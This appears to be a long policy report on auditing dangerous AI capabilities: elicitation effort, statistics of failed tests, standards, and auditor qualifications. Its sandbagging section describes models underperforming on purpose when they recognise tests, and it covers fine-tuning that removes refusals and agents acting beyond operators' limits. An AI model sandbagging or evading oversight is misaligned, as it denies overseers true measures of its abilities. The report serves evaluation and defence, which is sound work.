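UK AISI found different lags for the same model on two kinds of hacking test. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking. UK AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found for hacking falls within the range UK AISI found, though for a later model.

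CAISI and DeepSeek come closer to a real disagreement, since both assessed V4's general ability. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks put V4 level with closed models that were only about two months old. CAISI's own benchmarks put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Faulty test runs probably don't explain the difference, because CAISI ran the model on its own rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. The two evaluators differed over which benchmarks best represent general ability.

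That choice has a large effect because V4 trails by much more in some subjects than in others. In CAISI's tests, it scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking puzzles, it scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who used mostly maths would therefore find a shorter lag than one who used mostly hacking. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, which is reasonable, but other weightings are defensible too. It also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick those on which V4 did badly.

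The lag may also depend on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions or choose which results to report. This could explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight, but Epoch AI averages over several models while CAISI's figure is for one, and the benchmarks differ in other ways. Measuring the effect of private questions would require calculating one model's lag on both kinds of benchmark with the same method.

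Elicitation effort could also affect the estimates. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token limits. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, counted by a weighted formula. A low limit hardly changes the lag if it reduces every model's score alike, but it makes the lag look shorter if the newest closed models gain the most from extra tokens. UK AISI checked this for its short hacking tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. However, it did not try to elicit more from the open models, and it thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

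A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leading models are. CAISI converts its results into a single scale on which every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). If closed models suddenly improve, the difference in ability can grow much larger while the lag in months barely changes. Security teams may want the lag, because it suggests how long they have before attackers can download today's best hacking abilities. A regulator deciding whether an open model is already dangerous needs to know its absolute ability, which none of these lags measures.

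## What can an auditor conclude when a capability is not found?

A regulator who has to decide whether a model is dangerous will often have only failed tests to go on, and failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model breaks into a test server, the auditor can publish the setup, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it and check for a grading error or a memorised answer. If the result holds up, Barnett and Thiergart consider it conclusive proof that the model has the ability. If the model doesn't get in, repeating the test only confirms that this setup doesn't work, and a better auditor might still have succeeded.

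Barnett and Thiergart give an early example. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several. The 5% may have been accurate for its setup, but anyone who took it as the model's limit underestimated the model by a factor of at least 14.

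### What zero successes can show

Even within one setup, an auditor can miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run of n failures would have a probability of only 5%:

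(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails all n independent trials, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. This comes from setting the probability of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05, where p is the success rate, and taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. After 100 failures, the bound is about 3%. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that a bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995.

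*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to tests for harmful answers, but the calculation is the same for successful attacks. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that gave a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none on this test.

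A low bound may not be reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.57%, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Long runs in AISI's hacking tests cost an average of $10 each, so at that price 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000. The attacker could make that many attempts only if the target didn't notice.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose an auditor makes 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and all 500 fail. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than attempts at 500 different tasks. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of attempts by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the 500 attempts count as about 147 independent attempts.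 The bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%, though Kaur warns that putting the smaller number into the formula is only an approximation.

More attempts under one setup don't bound the model's success rate under another. If the model in the invented hacking audit had made 3,000 attempts under e2 and failed every one, the auditor could have put its success rate under e2 below 0.1%, but its score under e4, which nobody tried, could still have been 72%. To extend the bound to untested setups, the auditor needs some reason to believe that no available setup is much better than the ones she tested.

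Readers often lack the numbers to calculate even the narrower bound. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

### How likely was the auditor to succeed?

A failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher would probably have found the capability if it existed. Kaur's method makes this precise. Let q1 be the probability that the auditor's procedure elicits the capability from a model that has it, and q0 the probability that it appears to do so from a model that lacks it. After a failed search,

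new odds = old odds × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

When an audit team doesn't find a dangerous capability, what a regulator should conclude depends on how likely the team was to find it if it existed. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the capability, and that neither of two teams ever reports a capability that isn't there. The first team would find a real one 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to 9% if the first team finds nothing, but only to 33% if the second team finds nothing.

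Kaur counts a whole campaign by one expert as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the expert bases each attempt on the ones before. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Even then, two teams that rely on the same published methods may overlook the same setup, so their failures may not be fully independent.

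An auditor can estimate q1 by running a positive control, which means applying the same procedure to a model known to have the capability. A control can also reveal faulty equipment, such as the Palisade harness that could not connect to external machines, because a capable model would have failed in it too.

Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. A high success rate on a reference model also does not guarantee success on the model under audit, which may be better at recognising tests and behave differently when it recognises one.

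### Can the auditor stand in for the attacker?

The argument in Redwood Research's essay only requires the auditor to elicit at least as much from a model as the relevant actor could, not the most the model can do. In the notation of the first section, if her best score is at least C(m, A) and is below the danger threshold, then C(m, A) is also below the threshold. She doesn't need to try every setup available to the actor, as long as none of them would score higher than her best one.

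The EU's code for AI developers requires elicitation to match the capabilities of those who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The argument is valid, but its premise is hard to establish. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of its team of 100 contractors with those of the whole likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. This is the right comparison because only one attacker has to succeed. If each of 1,000 amateur hackers had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a good setup that the auditor had missed, the chance that at least one would find it would be 99%. Professional evaluators can't assume they will beat a crowd, since outside teams beat Palisade's own agent in its contest.

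Actors with more money than the auditor are harder to assess. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate. A state may have little reason to spend heavily on elicitation if its own experts can already do what the model would do. It has more reason if the model offers new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper.

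Evaluators can partly make up for having less money than an attacker by using versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the attacker steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and can fine-tune it too.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on OpenAI's gpt-oss models before their weights were released. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, and could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch. They trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then to do biology tasks with a web browser and to solve hacking puzzles. Overall, the resulting models scored below OpenAI's o3,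 which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level.

This is good evidence about an attacker with that budget, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It is weaker evidence about a state that could spend much more. On four further biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3, so even a small error could change the conclusion about biology. Wallace and colleagues only briefly tried different scaffolds for hacking, and found little benefit. They worked for the company that wanted to release the model, which is a reason for a second team to repeat the test.

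The premise can also be true on the day of the audit and false a year later. Redwood Research suggests retesting models as scaffolds and training methods improve. The auditor's team can use the same newly published methods as lone attackers, so it should be able to stay ahead of them. Retesting works only while the developer controls the model. If a new method made gpt-oss dangerous, a retest could reveal the problem, but OpenAI could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

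### Models that underperform on purpose

Even if an auditor is more skilled than any attacker, her failure to find a capability does not prove that attackers can't use it, because the model may be sandbagging. A model that hides an ability only when it recognises a test may perform better for an attacker than for her. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that dangerous capability tests assume the model is doing its best. Barnett and Thiergart think that a model acting on its own, without an attacker, might use abilities no human evaluator can elicit.

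One response is to argue that sandbagging is unlikely, for example because the model can't devise such a strategy or because its scores follow the expected trend. Redwood Research found this argument plausible for the models available when it wrote, which it thought could barely reason about such strategies. That assumption is no longer safe, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that frontier models already have many of the necessary skills, including recognising tests and imitating weaker systems.

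The other response is to use elicitation that works even if the model is sandbagging. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested several methods on models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Some had a new kind of password lock, designed to be harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability with both kinds of lock, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the new lock. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever auditors have the access.

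A later paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), partly revises the result on steering. It found that a different form of steering worked about as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions with the ordinary lock, but failed against the harder lock.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave auditors a more realistic problem. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify them. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They were confident that just one model was fit for release, and it was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly.

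Training was much better at restoring performance than at exposing sandbaggers. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance, though the researchers showed this for one of them only after the game. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what an attacker could get out of the model, because the higher score counts whatever the reason.

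The auditor needs a correct example of the task she is testing. Training on other tasks did not reliably remove the sandbagging, and there may be nobody who can write an example for abilities beyond those of human experts. She could instead reward the model for good results, but it might avoid its best strategies, so that training never reinforces them. The evidence also comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging could be harder to remove from a model that developed it on its own.

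### How to word a negative conclusion

A negative conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. The table lists some possible wordings, from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of the capability." | Any failed test | The auditor barely tried |
| "The success rate on these tasks with this setup is below 1% (95% confidence)." | About 300 independent failures and a full description of the setup | Another setup works |
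| "A team that finds this capability in 90% of control models did not find it here." | Results from enough control models that resemble the target | This model is harder to elicit from than the controls |
| "Actor X could not reach it with budget Y." | Evidence that the team can match X, plus fine-tuning to counter sandbagging | Better methods appear later |
| "Actor X could not reach it with budget Y before date Z." | All of the above, plus a forecast of better methods and cheaper compute | The forecast is wrong |
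| "The model cannot do it." | None that current tests can provide | |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the larger model "did not reach High capability" in biology, chemistry or hacking, even with robust fine-tuning. This conclusion, together with Wallace and colleagues' description of the adversary, comes close to the fourth wording. The fifth wording would have been much harder to justify, because people can keep modifying the published weights for years.

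The first wording is the least useful because it is equally true after an afternoon's work and after a six-month campaign. But a more specific conclusion can mislead if the auditor guessed the details. "Budget Y" should include skilled staff as well as compute, since an actor with $1 million and no experts may get less from a model than an expert with $10,000.

### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for capability that the auditor failed to elicit. Redwood Research accepts some remaining underperformance after elicitation if the margin is wide enough to cover it. In the invented hacking audit, Auditor A measured 38% against a threshold of 50%. The model would still have passed with a 10-point margin but would have failed with a 15-point margin. Failing was the right result because the actor could reach 72%.

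Auditor A could not have known that the true gap was 34 points, but could have looked at past score gains from better setups. Those gains vary widely, from almost nothing for a larger token budget on HealthBench to 36 points for a different harness on ARC-AGI-3. If the auditor uses 36 points as the margin, they can conclude that a model is below a 50% threshold only if it scores below 14%.

One objection is that margins this wide would make every capable model fail. The audit would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and developers would have little reason to pay for good elicitation. Kaur shows how quickly a strict standard can become impossible to meet. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%,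 and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. For still rarer harms, Kaur recommends that regulators ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

The objection is a good reason not to impose one wide margin on every audit, but a narrower margin doesn't make the evidence stronger. It would be better to let auditors earn a narrower margin by showing that they elicit well. For Kaur's regulator and the two teams described earlier, approving the release would take two independent failed campaigns at a 90% detection rate, or seven at 50%. This would reward skill, but it requires control models that are as hard to elicit capabilities from as the real model.

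In some cases every model fails because all of them are over the threshold. Even on the lowest of METR's three estimates, and with no safety margin added, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed the one-hour threshold that METR suggested in 2024. Its developer could no longer argue that the model is incapable, so it would have to argue that safeguards make the model safe.

### Expiry dates

An auditor can estimate how long a negative finding will hold from the model's distance to the threshold and the speed at which elicitation improves. Suppose a model scores 20%, the threshold is 50%, and the auditor wants a 10-point margin below it. If better scaffolds and cheaper compute raise the score an actor can achieve by 2 points a month, the finding holds for (50 − 10 − 20) / 2 = 10 months.

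An expiry date assumes that elicitation improves steadily, but another advance like Project Naptime would make the conclusion obsolete at once. The date should therefore come with a list of events that would void the conclusion early, such as a much better scaffold, a new tool, a large fall in prices or a theft of the weights.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains parts of such a system. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by criteria such as time, user access or the compute available when the model runs. They must also review their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. But that review covers the company's procedures and whether it has followed them, so a developer could complete it without repeating the elicitation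 behind an old negative finding.

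## How much elicitation effort should an audit require?

A negative finding can reassure a regulator only if the auditor searched hard, so the regulator may want to require a minimum amount of elicitation effort. The rule could specify the resources the auditor gets, the attacker she must match, the steps she must follow, or the point at which she may stop. Most published proposals leave the amount of effort to somebody's judgement.

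### Time, compute and staff

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer that signs the Code agrees to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The developer must also provide adequate staff, enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and engineering support, partly to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The appendix gives no figures for compute, staff or engineering, and a developer that brings in an external evaluator may take the evaluator's word that it has adequate staff.

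Developers choose whether to sign the Code. Those who do can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and the European AI Office assesses whether they comply. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act.

Evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. (They describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code gives them only as an example.) They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompts and public benchmarks but usually can't build a scaffold for the model, adapt their methods or re-run failed tests. That longer work produced the large gains in earlier experiments.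 Palisade's redesign of its hacking agent, for instance, took about five weeks.

Longer access burdens the developer, whose staff must support the evaluators while the release waits. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model may change a good deal in the 20 days before release, so the evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets.

Calendar time is a poor measure of effort unless the rule also covers staffing. One person working twenty business days puts in 160 hours. A whole team had that much time in the first round of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, and it failed to classify most of the models correctly. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so that more time means more expert hours, but a company could double the time, halve the team, and satisfy a rule about days without adding effort.

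The number of hours spent on elicitation is a poor guide to results. In Palisade's contest, an agent that took 17 hours to prepare did as well as one that took about 500. Still, a regulator can easily check days and hours, and a required minimum rules out the worst audits, in which nobody had time to read the logs.

### Matching an attacker

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. They must also test the model as they expect it to be used, including with the scaffolds and tools of products they plan to build on it. For example, testing in a plain chat window is not enough if the developer plans to put the model into a programming tool with terminal access.

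An advantage of this approach is that the minimum rises as attackers improve, without anyone having to amend the text. But matching an attacker is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose an auditor and an attacker each try ten setups from the same large pool, choosing at random, and no two setups are the same or score the same. The best of the 20 is equally likely to be any of them, so there is a 50% chance that the attacker has it. In general, if the auditor tries n setups and all attackers together try m, then

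chance that an attacker finds a better setup = m / (n + m).

If everyone chose setups at random, the auditor would have to try nine times as many as all the attackers together to reduce the chance that an attacker finds a better one to 10%. Her real odds may be better, because a skilled auditor doesn't choose at random and attackers often copy published setups that she has already tried. The attacker's setup may also be only slightly better, in which case a safety margin would cover the difference. But Redwood Research's argument assumes that the attacker would do no better than the auditor, and an auditor who only matches the attacker's effort has not shown this.

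The Code also lets the developer write the risk scenarios, including the description of the attacker. A scenario about lone amateurs requires much less elicitation than one about a criminal group with its own programmers. A developer should at least state the attacker's skills and budget, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss.

None of Appendix 3 applies to the lighter tests that signatories run at trigger points. Developers use the results of those tests to help decide whether to look more closely or repeat the full assessment. If a light test misses a new capability because of poor elicitation, the developer may never run the stronger test that would have found it.

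### Prescribed steps

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the evaluator needs one set of tasks for development and another for the final test. She starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. The scaffold should at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line, and handle tasks too long for its memory. If she has several versions of the model or scaffold, she uses whichever does best.

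Next she runs the development tasks, finds the main causes of failure, and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals are spurious failures, and so are unchecked answers submitted with most of the token budget left. She has to fix all spurious failures. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a real failure, which she only has to make an honest attempt to fix. She repeats this process until she has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. Then she runs the final test.

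Afterwards, the auditor reads every run that fell short of the best possible score and writes down why it did. She also states that she knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and doesn't expect another team to raise the test score by much. METR suggests checking these claims later by asking another team to try.

An outsider can check most of this procedure by reading transcripts, which makes it easier to verify than a required number of days of effort. But how failures are sorted depends on the evaluator's skill. METR counts a failure as real if it has no obvious fix, even if better tools would fix it, as long as those tools would take a lot of work to find or build. Before Project Naptime, for example, an evaluator could have classified most of GPT-4 Turbo's failures to exploit buffer overflows as real and stopped. METR's recommendations are also voluntary.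 It described them as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

The AI Security Institute's checklist applies only to its own researchers. They must report results in a common format and try every prompting technique that could improve performance. The second requirement is demanding, but researchers could disagree about when they had met it.

In the United States, NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, for technical staff at developers, evaluators and companies that use AI. Comments on the first public draft closed at the end of March 2026, and the international network's July 2026 guidance still refers to that draft. Voluntary practices can gain force if other institutions rely on them. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance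 and insurance underwriting.

DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French summary of the draft, mentions a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. The limit makes comparisons fairer, because no model can win just by using far more compute than the others. But it is a maximum, and an audit for dangerous capabilities needs a minimum. METR's limit in 2024 was also 500,000 tokens, and every model that has completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack needed at least 60 times as many. Weighted and ordinary tokens are not directly comparable, but any fixed budget is likely to go out of date within a year or two.

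The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft with more detail on elicitation for third-party evaluators. Its main safeguard is to split the tasks into three sets, one each for exploration, tuning and the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning, and they should record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why.

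The split leaves few tasks for the final score when the benchmark is small. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks, so an evaluator might use 2 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 10 for the final score. If the model solves half of the final ten with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. The Network notes that the absolute number of tasks in a set usually matters more than its share of the benchmark. An evaluator with few tasks of her own could tune on public puzzles and keep all of hers for the final score, if the two sets are similar enough.

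The Network's guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to them too. Scaffolds and token budgets make the most difference in these tests.

| Proposal | What it fixes | Minimum | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.4 | Resources | "Adequate" time, compute and staff, with 20 business days as an example | Developers who sign |
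| EU Code, Appendix 3.2 | Attacker and expected use | State of the art, and at least a match for relevant misuse actors | Developers who sign |
| METR's guidelines | Steps and a stopping rule | Fix all spurious failures and address at least the five main causes | Nobody |
| AI Security Institute's checklist | Steps | Baseline, pilot study and a thorough search of prompts | The Institute's researchers |
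| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Steps | Practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results | Nobody |
| The Network's guidance | Steps | Separate tasks for exploration, tuning and the final score | Nobody |

### When to stop

An auditor can stop once her best score is above the danger threshold and she has ruled out luck and grading errors, because more elicitation could only raise the score. She has to meet a minimum level of effort only if she wants to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

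For that case, a regulator could tie the effort to its results instead of setting a number of days. Let M(t) be the auditor's best score on the tuning tasks after t days of work. She may stop when

M(t) − M(t − w) < d,

that is, when the last w days have raised her best score by less than d points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her best score after each five-day week is 31%, 44%, 50% and 51%. With w at five days and d at 2 points, she may stop after the fourth week. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar rule to decide when a model had levelled off as its token budget grew.

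This rule requires more work on models whose scores keep rising and less on models whose scores don't. Its weakness is that a score can stop rising either because the model has reached its limit or because the auditor has run out of ideas. An auditor who wants to finish early can also exploit the rule, since a week of bad ideas is unlikely to raise the score. The regulator could reduce both problems by requiring the auditor to try changes to each main part of the setup, such as the tools, the scaffold, the token budget and fine-tuning, before a week without improvement counts as a reason to stop.

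Covering the whole setup matters because small losses multiply. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine parts. If each part retains 95% of the performance that the best choice would give, the nine together retain 63%. At 90% each, they retain 39%. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice a good choice in one part can make up for a poor one in another.

The auditor can use her long runs to plot the score at every token budget up to the cap, instead of choosing a single stopping point. A regulator worried about someone with little money can look at the left end of the curve, and one worried about an organised group can look at the right. If tokens become cheaper next year, both can look further to the right, up to the cap, without paying for a new audit. If the curve is still rising at the cap, readers can see that the model might have done better with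 more tokens.

A similar curve for staff time is harder to produce. A computer can start each run afresh, but a team can't forget what it has learned, so the auditor gets only one curve, from one sequence of ideas. Even so, a dated record of the team's best score so far would show whether it had stopped improving weeks before the work ended or was still improving on the last day.

### The same setup or the best one

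If every auditor had to use the same setup, their results would be easy to compare, but the setup would suit some models better than others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower with ARC Prize's Standard harness than with the harness that had OpenAI's own features. If auditors instead tune the setup to each model, the scores come closer to each model's maximum, but a difference between two models' scores may then reflect how well the auditors tuned each setup.

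The Network resolves part of this conflict by treating grading separately. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. For example, they have to hold a prompt constant to find out which model responds better to it.

An auditor can also run a standard setup unchanged and then, in an open-ended round, try to raise the score by any means the relevant actor could use. The first score is for comparing models, and the second is for comparing with a danger threshold.

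The two scores together also help explain disagreements. In the invented hacking audit, Auditors A and B both measured 31% with the terminal-only setup, which in effect served as a standard baseline, so their later scores of 38% and 57% probably differed because of elicitation. If B had measured 45% at the baseline, both auditors would have had reason to look for a fault first, as the US, UK and Singapore institutes did when their scores on the school maths test didn't match.

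The baseline goes out of date as scaffolds improve, but once it is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with those of older models. Auditors could run both the old and new baselines on a few models before dropping the old one, to see how much of the change in scores came from the setup. The open round has no fixed setup, so it doesn't need this updating.

A common objection to minimum standards is that people do no more than the minimum. The risk is serious here because a developer who wants to release a model has no reason to pay for an extra week that might push the score over the threshold, and an evaluator on a fixed fee has no financial reason to offer one. Evaluators now often get so much less than 20 days that a minimum would be an improvement even if nobody exceeded it, but that may not remain true.

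METR's declaration offers some protection, because an auditor who has vouched that another team wouldn't do much better risks her reputation if one does. A regulator could strengthen this by paying a second team to try to beat a sample of audit scores. Palisade's contest suggests that modest prizes can attract teams able to do this. For biology or serious hacking, only vetted teams could take part.

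### What auditors report

Regulators can't enforce a minimum level of effort if auditors don't report what they did. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often academic researchers report their setups. In a database of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, they found 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 of these, and used a language model to look for details of the setup in each.

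In these full texts, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model, and none of the 705 education papers did. The overall share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the first months of 2026. Only 18.4% of papers gave the date of the test, which readers need in order to tell which methods were available at the time.

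These are academic papers, and professional auditors may report more. A paper that doesn't describe its setup may still have used a good one. But McFadyen and colleagues, whose sources included developers' own reports, found that token limits often go unreported too.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting setups, and want journals to enforce it and funders to require it for grants. For an audit, the list would also need the staff hours, calendar days and money spent, and the setups the auditor tried and abandoned. A reporting rule adds very little work and helps readers judge whether the effort was enough for their purpose, though it doesn't directly improve elicitation. It should probably come before any rule about how much effort an audit requires, because regulators can't set a sensible amount until they know what auditors do now.

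Full publication could help attackers, who could follow the description of the setup that finally worked. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers' internal test transcripts, which might reveal scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest redacting the transcripts or showing them only to evaluators with strong security. An auditor could similarly publish the amount of effort and the resulting curve, and give the setup only to the regulator and the developer.

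### Who pays

A large organisation can afford the compute for a thorough hacking audit. A long run costs the AI Security Institute about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks in ten different setups would cost about $50,000. Other tests are more expensive, and staff may cost more than compute. A small evaluator may not be able to afford either.

The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. One way to save money is to tune with a small token budget and use the large one only for the final score, but this can backfire if the setup that works best in short runs is not the best in long ones. Another way is to run the baseline on every task and the open round on only some of them.

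Under the EU Code, the developer must give external evaluators adequate time and other resources, so a small evaluator need not bear the cost alone. But a developer that supplies the compute also influences how much elicitation the auditor can do. The Code allows a developer to go without external evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the minimum elicitation effort were set so high that few evaluators could afford it, more developers would qualify for this exception.

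### Containment

Stronger elicitation also makes the test more dangerous. To find the limit of a model's hacking ability, the auditor removes its safeguards, gives it better tools, and lets it work for millions of tokens. If the model then attacks something outside the test, it has all of those advantages.

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices concern agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine the limits their operators have set. Under the practices, operators should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, and confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. Operators should also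 notify the government.

Evaluators can also pose a risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a real cyberattack, and that what an honest one learns about bypassing safeguards could leak. The EU Code tells developers to consider these risks and put suitable security in place when they give evaluators deeper access.

Containment can also lower the score. The simplest precaution is to cut the test machine off from the internet, but a model may then fail because it can't download a program that any real attacker would have. In the Network's joint exercise, both models similarly failed one task because a file was missing. METR's guidelines count overly strict isolation as a bug in the test. The auditor can avoid this by putting copies of the necessary files and services inside the isolated network. A minimum standard should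 include the engineering time this takes.

An auditor who can't contain a model safely should elicit less and say so in her report. Her score is then weaker evidence that the model is safe. Starting with the standard setup also helps, because if the model is already above the threshold with ordinary tools, she doesn't need to build a more dangerous version unless the regulator wants to know how far above the threshold it is.

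## What qualifications should AI auditors have?

Giving an audit team 20 days and a large token budget doesn't help much if nobody on the team is good at elicitation, so a regulator may also want to restrict who does audits. An auditor of dangerous capabilities has to understand the subject, such as virology or network security, and know how to get a model to show what it can do. Degrees and work experience are some evidence of subject knowledge but only weak evidence of elicitation skill. Most rules so far rely on them anyway, or on general words such as "competence".

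### The EU Code

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, developers must form evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
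- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Someone with a PhD in virology can probably tell whether a model's laboratory protocol would work, which matters for grading. But they may never have built a scaffold or learned to spot a faulty tool in a log. The same is true of many people with three years' experience in network security.

The second qualification is more relevant to elicitation, but designing a test takes different skills from getting a high score on it. InterCode's creators would presumably meet this criterion for hacking, yet Palisade's redesigned agent solved far more of their tasks than an agent based on their own design, using the same model. InterCode's creators were building a benchmark rather than looking for a model's limit, so the comparison doesn't count against their work, but it shows that a regulator can't infer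 elicitation skill from a published benchmark.

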